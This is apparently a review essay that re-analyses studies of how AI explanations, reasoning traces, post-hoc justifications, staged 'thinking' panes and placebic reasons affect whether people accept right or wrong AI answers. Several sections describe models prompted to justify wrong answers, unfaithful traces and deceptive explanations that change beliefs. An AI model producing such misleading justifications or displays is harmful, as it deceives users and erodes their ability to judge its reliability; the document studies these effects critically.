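- acceptance rate for right answers = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*
- acceptance rate for wrong answers = *r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)
- discrimination = (1 − *r*) × (2*h* − 1)

The results for bare answers fit *r* = 0.45 and *h* = 0.40, so hunches were right 40 per cent of the time, consistent with how the questions were chosen. When hunches are usually wrong, discrimination is negative, and following Theta more often brings it closer to zero even if people learn nothing about which answers are right. With explanations, *r* rises to 0.61, which alone would move discrimination from −11 to about −8, roughly half of the improvement in the table.

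On questions where hunches are right 60 per cent of the time, the same rise in deference would reduce discrimination from +11 to +8. The improvement without sources in Kim and colleagues' figures is therefore poor evidence that explanations help people spot wrong answers. Sources slightly reduced deference, which by itself would have made discrimination a little worse. Discrimination instead rose to +5.2, so participants must have obtained some information about which answers were right.

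Parts of the answer key are also open to dispute. According to the key, our eyes have more than a million moving parts, but the explanation for that answer includes the caveat that each component "may not be a moving part per se". A careful participant who rejected Theta's answer for that reason would have counted as wrong.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Another gave the water content of skin as 64 per cent and that of the lungs as 83 per cent, then concluded that skin contains the higher percentage.

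Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. They paid some attention to the content, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers that the explanations undermined.

The inconsistent explanations also lowered average acceptance of wrong answers. Across responses with and without sources, participants accepted about 73 per cent of wrong answers that had no explanation, and a consistent explanation raised acceptance by about 10 points. The rise was similar for right answers, at about 9 points, and all of their explanations were consistent.

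This comparison is rough because the contradictions arose by chance on three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable even without the contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using consistent and inconsistent explanations for both right and wrong answers to the same questions. All of its responses had explanations, so the study can't show the effect of adding one. Participants were less likely to accept inconsistent responses after watching a short video that presented language models as machines.

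Contradictions may also be less common in everyday errors than in this experiment. A model asked to defend a false answer may well give the true figures in its explanation, as it did for Brazil. If the model has the figures wrong to begin with, its explanation can be consistent.

### Sources, and how rarely people opened them

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. Nothing else in the experiment improved both rates. The sources came from the search engine Perplexity and were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so someone who opened one could often find the correct answer.

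Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, the rate was 64 per cent. Participants accepted wrong answers 63 per cent of the time when they opened a source, 76 per cent when they left the sources unopened, and about 81 per cent when there were no sources. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so we can't attribute these differences entirely to reading the sources.

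When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, undoing most of the sources' benefit. Participants nevertheless rated this combination highest for justification and usefulness when Theta was right. If acceptance rates stayed the same, adding an explanation to sources would lead to more correct decisions whenever the model is right more than 57 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current models are far more accurate than Theta, which was right 50 per cent of the time, so in ordinary use the combination could well lead to more correct decisions overall, though people would accept a larger share of the model's errors.

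Original material also worked better than explanations in a different task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full document, retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with passages than with the full document, and the quality of their work was comparable. They were also fast with explanations, but they relied too heavily on the AI and became less accurate.

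### Longer explanations

If explanations work partly by looking thorough, longer ones should be more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 179 people, who estimated the probability that each answer from three models was correct. The explanations were post-hoc, because the researchers obtained each answer first and then prompted the model again to explain it.

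Participants' questions came with a long explanation, a short one or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Short explanations made people more confident in the answer than the statement alone did, and long ones increased their confidence further.

The longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two. The AUC for the models' internal probabilities was much higher, between 0.75 and 0.78 on the questions in the study.

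A longer explanation usually gives more reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the number of words or to the number of apparent reasons. Steyvers and colleagues suspect it was the number of words, and argue that people process explanations shallowly. Participants also lacked expertise in most of the topics, so they may have been unable to assess the additional reasons however carefully they read.

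The wording mattered too. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the model's answers, even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. In cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants had chosen the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and those who suspected an error generally didn't know the correct answer.

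### Tasks where people can judge for themselves

Both of these studies used questions that participants could seldom answer alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the 320 participants could use a table of facts to make their own predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

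Participants followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03), but explanations made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Because the model is usually right, an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong predictions should have raised accuracy a little. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. Reliance levelled off as explanations became more persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to keep rising. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

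Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer by showing the answer first and the explanation second. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants' accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 49 per cent after they saw an explanation, which was either written or shown as a heatmap. Their confidence did not change after the answer but rose after the explanation.

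The same researchers got a very different result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT's answers were right on six of the ten questions each participant saw.

| LSAT questions | Answer alone | With ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

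Here the explanation helped people use the right answers and recover from the wrong ones. The second row counts only participants who found the correct answer themselves, so it doesn't show exactly how many accepted the wrong one, but at most 52.5 per cent of those given an explanation did. Participants with explanations also did better than the model, which was right 60 per cent of the time.

This is the clearest case of explanations improving decisions in these experiments, but each condition had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which suggests that one of them is a mistake. If the result holds up, a likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. To check a claim that Brazil has most of South America's people, a reader has to know the populations or look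 them up, unless the explanation gives them. That can't be the whole reason, because explanations of the LSAT questions written by human experts helped much less than ChatGPT's. Participants who saw the experts' explanations reached only 55.5 per cent accuracy.

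## Reasoning shown before the answer and justification written after it

In most of the experiments described so far, a model justified an answer that was already fixed. Chatbots built on reasoning models also often show users the reasoning trace or a summary of it. The trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be a better guide to whether the answer is right than a justification written afterwards.

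Palod and colleagues tested this directly. They write in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only a dual explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their results, traces helped people about as much as dual explanations did, which contradicts part of that summary.

### Exam problems with money at stake

Each participant saw eight problems from a benchmark based on the entrance examination for India's engineering colleges, and the AI's answer was wrong for half of them. Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could not check the answers themselves, like users who bring a model a problem beyond their own ability. Participants received three dollars plus 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right, so accepting a wrong answer meant missing a bonus, unlike in the headline survey.

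Each participant saw only one of five formats:

- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by a separate model
- the answer with a post-hoc justification of up to 250 words
- the answer with a dual explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

One model solved the problem, and a second model wrote the post-hoc justification. The second model's prompt contained the problem and the answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, its explanation was therefore deceptive, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the second model had no record of how the first had reached it.

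One problem, which involves evaluating an integral, shows how much the texts differed. The AI correctly chooses π²/4 − 2. In the trace, it recalls a shortcut based on symmetry, questions whether it is valid, derives it again, works through the integral and finishes with remarks on how to format the answer. The post-hoc justification contains much the same mathematics, laid out as a tidy textbook solution.

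### Traces against dual explanations

The acceptance and false trust rates below come from Palod and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the acceptance rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Post-hoc justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
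| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

According to the abstract, traces and post-hoc justifications increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. This fits the results only for the justifications, and even those raised acceptance of wrong answers by just 3.8 points. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones.

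Every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone did. Discrimination was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with dual explanations, so the claim that only dual explanations improved it has even less support. With trace summaries, people also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, though by smaller amounts than with dual explanations. Palod and colleagues also describe the dual explanation as the only format with both effects.

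False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when participants saw no explanation. Traces and justifications slightly reduced it in this experiment, although the article warns that they "engender false trust". The warning holds only in that false trust stayed above 40 per cent in every condition, when accepting answers at random would have produced 50 per cent.

People accepted wrong answers least often with dual explanations, which is the format's one advantage in these figures. This matters most where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. When the two errors are equally harmful, the better format depends on how often the model is right. If acceptance rates stayed the same with a model that was right nine times in ten, people would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly with traces, 66 per cent with dual explanations and 59 per cent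 with the answer only. All three are below the 90 per cent they would get by accepting every answer.

### How much a hundred judgements can show

Judging from the percentages, each condition had 24 or 25 people, who made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Participants accepted 110 of 192 answers both when they saw only the answer and when they also saw the dual explanation, but with the dual explanation seven more of the accepted answers were right. With a difference this small, another 24 people could easily produce a different result.

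The margin of error on each acceptance rate is about 10 points either way. For a difference in discrimination between two conditions, it is about 19 points, which is larger than any difference in the table. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points with traces and 13.6 points with justifications. These are the only differences that exceed their margin of error, and they barely exceed it, since it is 13 points. These margins were calculated as if all judgements were unrelated. They would probably be wider if they allowed for each person making eight judgements and for half of the judgements concerning the same four problems.

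Palod and colleagues did report significance tests. They ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems, with the dual explanation as the standard of comparison. Two of its results concern people's judgements:

- The odds of a correct judgement were 28 per cent lower with the answer only than with a dual explanation (p = 0.032).
- When the answer was wrong, the odds of accepting it were 73 per cent higher with a post-hoc justification than with a dual explanation (p = 0.017).

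These p values look too small. With roughly 190 yes-or-no judgements in each condition, the confidence interval for the first result should be about a third wider. Comparing the raw counts gives p values of about 0.15 and 0.12. The article's own separate estimates of the size of these two differences also have intervals that include zero.

The regression also does not support the contrast between dual explanations and traces, since accuracy barely differed between them (p = 0.93). Palod and colleagues did not test discrimination itself or compare traces directly with the answer alone. Their experiment is consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a sizeable one for any of the explanations.

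### Where the benefit of a dual explanation might come from

A dual explanation does more than present both sides, because the model that writes it re-examines the answer and may notice an actual mistake. For the integral, where the answer was right, the case against it consisted of mistakes that someone could have made. For example, the answer would have been option B if a certain intermediate result had been −1 instead of 1. A reader might reasonably be reassured that the objections identify no error in the solution. When the answer is wrong, one of the objections may be the real flaw. If so, the benefit depends on how well the second model can find mistakes, and would shrink on problems too hard for it.

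In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged questions with help from a language model that had its own guess at the answer. Some participants also saw model-written arguments for each of the two possible answers. When the model's guess was wrong, they were more accurate than participants who did not see the arguments (p < 0.001). This analysis was exploratory, and a gain on wrong guesses alone is hard to interpret. Arguments for both sides could make people doubt the model in general, which would raise their accuracy when it is wrong and lower it when it is right. The acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment show no sign of such harm, but the margins of error are too wide to rule it out.

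### A justification from a model that had not solved the problem

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0 per cent of the time for the post-hoc justification, 72.4 per cent for the dual explanation, 64.0 per cent for the trace summary and 56.5 per cent for the trace itself.

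This order is the reverse of what one would expect if people were judging the texts as accounts of how the answer was produced. The answering model produced only one of the four texts, the trace, on its way to the answer, and a model that had only read that answer wrote the justification. The 26.5-point gap between the two is about three times its margin of error, so it is much more certain than the differences in acceptance. It is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people can mistake an after-the-fact justification for an account of how an answer came about.

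A more innocent interpretation is that someone who answers yes may mean only that they followed the derivation and now see how to get to the answer. The screen introduced the justification with "This answer may be correct because" and did not claim to show the model's thinking. The yes-or-no question can't separate understanding the mathematics from understanding the model. Even so, readers who confuse the two will come away with a belief about the model that the text doesn't support.

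Readers can also use the published percentages to calculate how often people found each text helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

| | Called helpful, answer right | Called helpful, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc justification | 84% | 82% |
| Dual explanation | 76% | 69% |
| Trace summary | 66% | 62% |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

People found justifications of wrong answers almost exactly as helpful as justifications of right ones, which matches Kim and colleagues' finding that participants rated the two equally well. People found traces helpful less often when they led to wrong answers, but the 11-point difference is within its margin of error of about 14 points.

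Readers appear to have acted on that impression. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 89 per cent of right answers and 84 per cent of wrong ones, so whether an answer was right made little difference to whether they accepted it. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 53 per cent of right answers and 22 per cent of wrong ones. Most of the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers in the trace condition therefore came from traces that readers did not find helpful.

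One explanation is that a trace can look confused when the model is struggling, and readers take the confusion as a warning. A model told to write 250 words on why an answer is correct will produce orderly prose whether or not it struggled, which removes the warning. A summary may also hide some of the confusion, since its prompt asked for something concise and clear. This would explain why readers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw summaries, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. The effect would matter in practice because many commercial chatbots show users a tidied summary of the trace.

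### Who could solve the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in each group.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Post-hoc justification | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
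| Reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Trace summary | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Dual explanation | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no explanation, which could mean that explanations led some of them to abandon a correct view. But the figures imply that this group made only 11 judgements with traces and 13 with dual explanations, so one or two people could have produced the drop.

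The other two columns are based on larger samples. People who thought they might be able to solve the problem made more correct judgements with every kind of explanation than without one, and the most with the dual explanation. Presumably they knew enough to follow and weigh the arguments.

For people who could not solve the problem at all, the post-hoc justification was the least useful text. With it, their judgements were right 51.2 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, and 53.6 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. This false trust fell to 43.9 per cent with traces and 45.9 per cent with dual explanations. The margins of error are again around 10 points, so the order of the formats is uncertain. The pattern is still what we would expect if readers need some knowledge of the subject to benefit from a one-sided argument.

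### Reading a trace as a process account

If traces helped these participants, it was probably not because people could follow how the model used them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They took traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with no randomness in its output. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

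Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they saw a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw what the target would have become if the influential sentence had been missing. They chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Even when participants largely agreed, the most popular choice was right in only about 40 per cent of cases.

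In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. Most readers would trace it to the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length, but removing that sentence makes no difference, presumably because the length is also in the question. The target sentence depends instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that is removed, the model remarks on what it should find first.

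The example also shows the limits of the test. Removing a filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but nothing suggests that it would have changed the final answer. A reader who believes that the model multiplied 60 by three and by three again may be right about what the answer was based on and still get the test question wrong. Levy and colleagues show that people can't reconstruct the dependencies between sentences, but their test doesn't measure whether people also misjudge what determined the answer. That depends on whether the trace is faithful.

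### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

People can also read a trace to check whether its argument holds together. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this by deliberately inserting flaws. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description. A model that can interpret images wrote a step-by-step argument leading to a verdict that the action was acceptable or unacceptable.

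The researchers left some arguments intact and gave others one of three flaws. As an invented example, suppose an argument says that a car is parked in a bay for disabled drivers and displays no permit, so its driver is taking the space from someone who needs it.

- An omission would leave out the missing permit.
- A contradiction would have a later sentence assert that anyone may use the bay.
- A hallucination, meaning a detail with no basis in the picture or text, might add a woman in a wheelchair waiting behind the car.

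Each of the 800 participants saw one argument. They reported whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Half of the verdicts matched the annotators' consensus label for the situation in the original collection.

Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of arguments with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the intact arguments. When a step is missing, there is no text to object to, and some readers may have filled it in themselves because it seemed too obvious to state.

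Park and colleagues write in their abstract that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning", but the breakdown by verdict in their appendix is more mixed.

| | Verdict matches label: error reported | Verdict matches label: trust | Verdict differs: error reported | Verdict differs: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact argument | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
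| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

Flaws reduced trust. An invented detail lowered it by 1.4 points when the verdict matched the label. But the verdict had a larger effect. People trusted a system more when it reached the expected verdict using an invented detail (3.02) than when it reached the unexpected verdict through an intact argument (1.97).

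Disagreement with the verdict made people readier to report errors, but not noticeably better at telling contradictory arguments from intact ones. When the verdict was unexpected, they caught 82 per cent of contradictions instead of 55, but they also reported errors in 27 per cent of intact arguments instead of 4. The gap between contradictory and intact arguments was therefore 55 points with unexpected verdicts and 51 with expected ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable, since a reader who rejects a moral conclusion can fairly suspect the argument for it.

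Participants who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as those who had read an intact argument (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Missing a flaw may not have caused the higher trust, because the people who missed one had more often read an argument with a missing step or a verdict they expected, and both were associated with higher trust anyway. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

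They also report how often a missed flaw coincided with a score of at least 5 for agreement or trust. For missing steps, the main text gives 27.5 per cent, but the appendix gives 42 and 35 per cent for the two kinds of verdict, and no average of those can be 27.5. In all the figures, the combination was more common with missing steps than with the other flaws.

Asking everyone to look for errors before they rated their trust probably made them more careful than ordinary users, so the detection rates are likely higher than they would be in normal use. The arguments were also prepared for the experiment, with the verdict as one of the conditions. The study therefore tests how people assess supporting arguments, not how they respond to faithful or unfaithful accounts of how a model reached its answer.

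### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of each argument by adding hedging words such as "possibly" and "seems", or confident ones such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4 per cent of hedged arguments, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Average trust was 2.56 for hedged arguments and 2.70 for both neutral and confident ones.

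The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, the averages are too low to cover only flawed arguments, so they must also include intact ones, where reporting an error is a mistake. Confident wording may have made people less suspicious in general, reducing false alarms as well as correct detections. According to the article, the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people did miss some real flaws.

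The result differs from that of Steyvers and colleagues, who found that the words "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer. Their participants had little else to judge the answer by, whereas most people have their own opinion on a moral question. In both studies, people who responded to the wording were responding to something unrelated to how likely the model was to be right.

### A staged display of thinking

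Chatbots also display "thinking" that describes their supposed aims but gives no reasons for a particular answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Before the chatbot's advice appeared, one group saw a pane for five seconds saying that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive. Another group saw a pane about expertise, with phrases such as "grounded in reliable knowledge and best practices". A third group saw no pane.

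OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the pane's text and the advice in response to separate prompts. The advice prompt was the same for all three groups, so the declared aims apparently had no part in producing the advice. People who saw the expertise pane scored the chatbot at 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no pane (p = 0.03). Those who saw the emotional pane gave it 65.4, which was not significantly different from either. One participant appreciated "seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer", although the pane did not show that process.

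This seems to conflict with the headline survey, in which people ranked a claim of deep thought last. Survey participants saw that claim next to actual reasons, while each person here saw only one version. The pane also referred to the user's own problem, which may have made it more believable than a stock sentence.

The score that rose measured more than trust. One of the four statements behind it was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between the groups. The panes also added a five-second pause, which the group without a pane did not have and which may also have contributed to the rise. Several participants liked the pause, taking it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their situation, and one found it irritating. A version with the pause but no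 text would have separated the effect of the pause from that of the text. The experiment did not record whether anyone followed the advice, though some participants wrote that the display had made them more willing to do so.

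## Experiments with empty, misleading and deceptive explanations

The chatbot pane about expertise raised people's scores for the chatbot without giving a reason for any of the chatbot's advice. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists asked whether an empty reason works as well as a real one. Later researchers deliberately gave people false accounts of how a system worked, or arguments for false conclusions. These experiments can help show whether people respond to the content of an explanation or only to its presence.

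### Empty reasons at a photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested how closely people attend to the reasons they hear. A researcher approached people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to use it first. The researcher gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason was true but uninformative, since anyone who wants to use a photocopier has copies to make. Langer and colleagues called such reasons "placebic", after the placebo in medicine.

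The researcher asked to copy either five or 20 pages. A favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the researcher had more. The agreement rates below come from a summary by Silicon Canals, a news site, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
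| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% | +33 points | +1 point |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% | 0 points | +18 points |

The effect of a reason's presence is the rate for an empty reason minus the rate for no reason. The effect of its content is the rate for a real reason minus the rate for an empty one. For small favours, presence appears to account for the whole increase that a real reason produced over no reason, and for large favours it accounted for none of it.

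The groups were small, as the percentages and the total of 120 people fit groups of 15 or 16 for small favours and 24 or 25 for large ones. If so, nine of 15 people agreed to a small favour when given no reason and 14 of 15 agreed when given an empty one (p of about 0.08 by an exact test). There is stronger evidence that people agreed more often when given either kind of reason (p of about 0.01). The 18-point difference for large favours could easily be chance.

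Popular accounts often leave out the results for large favours. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an article in which a marketing professor cites the experiment as evidence that the word "because" makes people do what you want. At most, the experiment supports that advice for small favours.

Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) also challenged the idea that people ignore the reason. It reported four studies based on the same method, three of them at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the requester gave, which would not happen if people were reacting only to the word "because".

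### What would refute the mere-presence hypothesis

The mere-presence hypothesis is the idea that people accept a request or a claim more readily because a reason comes with it, whatever the reason is. In its strict form, it predicts a positive effect of presence and no effect of content. Any of these findings would count against it:

- An empty reason works no better than no reason.
- An informative reason works better than an empty one.
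- A bad reason makes people less willing to accept the claim than no reason would.

The results for large favours and Folkes's study are both evidence against the strict form. Langer and colleagues' results better fit a weaker form, in which the presence of a reason is enough when agreeing is little trouble or when people have no motive to think about the reason.

To test either form, researchers need at least three groups, with one given no reason, one given an empty reason and one given an informative reason. Most studies of language models have only the first and last of these. Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from having some text after the answer. Experiments also need both right and wrong answers, because the mere presence of an explanation should raise acceptance of both alike.

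### A diet app with empty explanations

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues ran an experiment with all three groups in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people with a background in IT used a phone app to make a diet plan for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

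Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, body mass index and how certain the system was. The researchers called these explanations "real", but they were false descriptions of the system, because the app was a mock-up and no algorithm had calculated its recommendations.

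| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The first two rows count people who agreed or strongly agreed. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group also agreed that the explanations had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked, although the texts contained nothing about this. The real explanations did have some advantage, since six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group.

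Unlike the headline survey, this experiment also recorded a choice. Eight of the 20 people given an explanation followed the recommendation against the mother's wishes, compared with none of the ten given no explanation (p of about 0.03 by an exact test). The eight were split equally between placebic and real explanations, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large difference between the two.

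The placebic explanations also had some content. One told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The "since" clause adds nothing, but the rest is a promise of a better diet. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who rejected it said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result. People may therefore have responded to the promise rather than to the presence of a reason. A group who saw the promise without the "since" clause would have settled this.

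Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. This would also address a problem in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where some participants may have rejected answers without explanations because those answers looked odd.

### False accounts of how a system works

A detailed explanation can still misdescribe the system it is about. *How Do I Fool You?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. According to *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), the study showed that people can craft explanations of such systems to mislead experts.

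In an invented example, a bank's classifier rejects loan applicants because of their nationality. Most applicants of that nationality live in a few districts, so a rule about districts predicts nearly all of the classifier's decisions. An auditor who sees only this rule may approve a system she would have rejected if she had known it used nationality. Although accurate, the rule is an unfaithful explanation because it leaves out what produced the decisions.

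A false account of the system is closer to the problem of unfaithful self-explanations than an argument for a wrong answer is. It also affects whether an auditor lets the system make thousands of decisions, whereas an argument for an answer affects whether a user accepts that answer. Still, someone outside the system produces these false accounts and knows what they hide. Fan and colleagues also argue that manipulations of this kind used fixed templates, which do not extend to the free-form prose of language models.

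Plausible but unfaithful explanations, which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call bogus, do not always increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, they asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers, and showed some of them an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions, and contrary to the mere-presence hypothesis, those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation.

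In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), by contrast, potentially misleading explanations raised trust. In this online experiment, 162 participants used an unreliable system for a task in which it was hard to tell whether the system was right. Those who saw the explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the system's predictions.

The tasks may account for the different results. A reason for a prediction gives people something to disagree with only if they already have a view, as most people do about pop songs. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

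### Arguments that false headlines are true

The largest of these experiments tested deceptive explanations, where the conclusion is false. It first appeared as a preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), and then as a conference paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). The conference paper's main results cover only news headlines. The preprint reports 1,192 participants, but its groups of 589 for headlines and 610 for trivia add up to 1,199.

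Each participant rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other saw the label followed by an explanation. About half the feedback each participant received was incorrect.

The explanations came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", regardless of whether the headline was true. They then selected for quality and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. An explanation counted as "honest" if its label was correct, whatever reason it gave. In one honest explanation, the reason the American health official Anthony Fauci had not won the Nobel Peace Prize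 was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009.

The last two columns of this table follow from the published regression. The starting beliefs are estimates that assume people who revised a rating moved it towards the label.

| Headline and feedback | Belief before (estimate) | After label alone | After label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | 3.3 | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True, labelled false | 3.3 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
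| False, labelled false | 2.0 | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False, labelled true | 2.0 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

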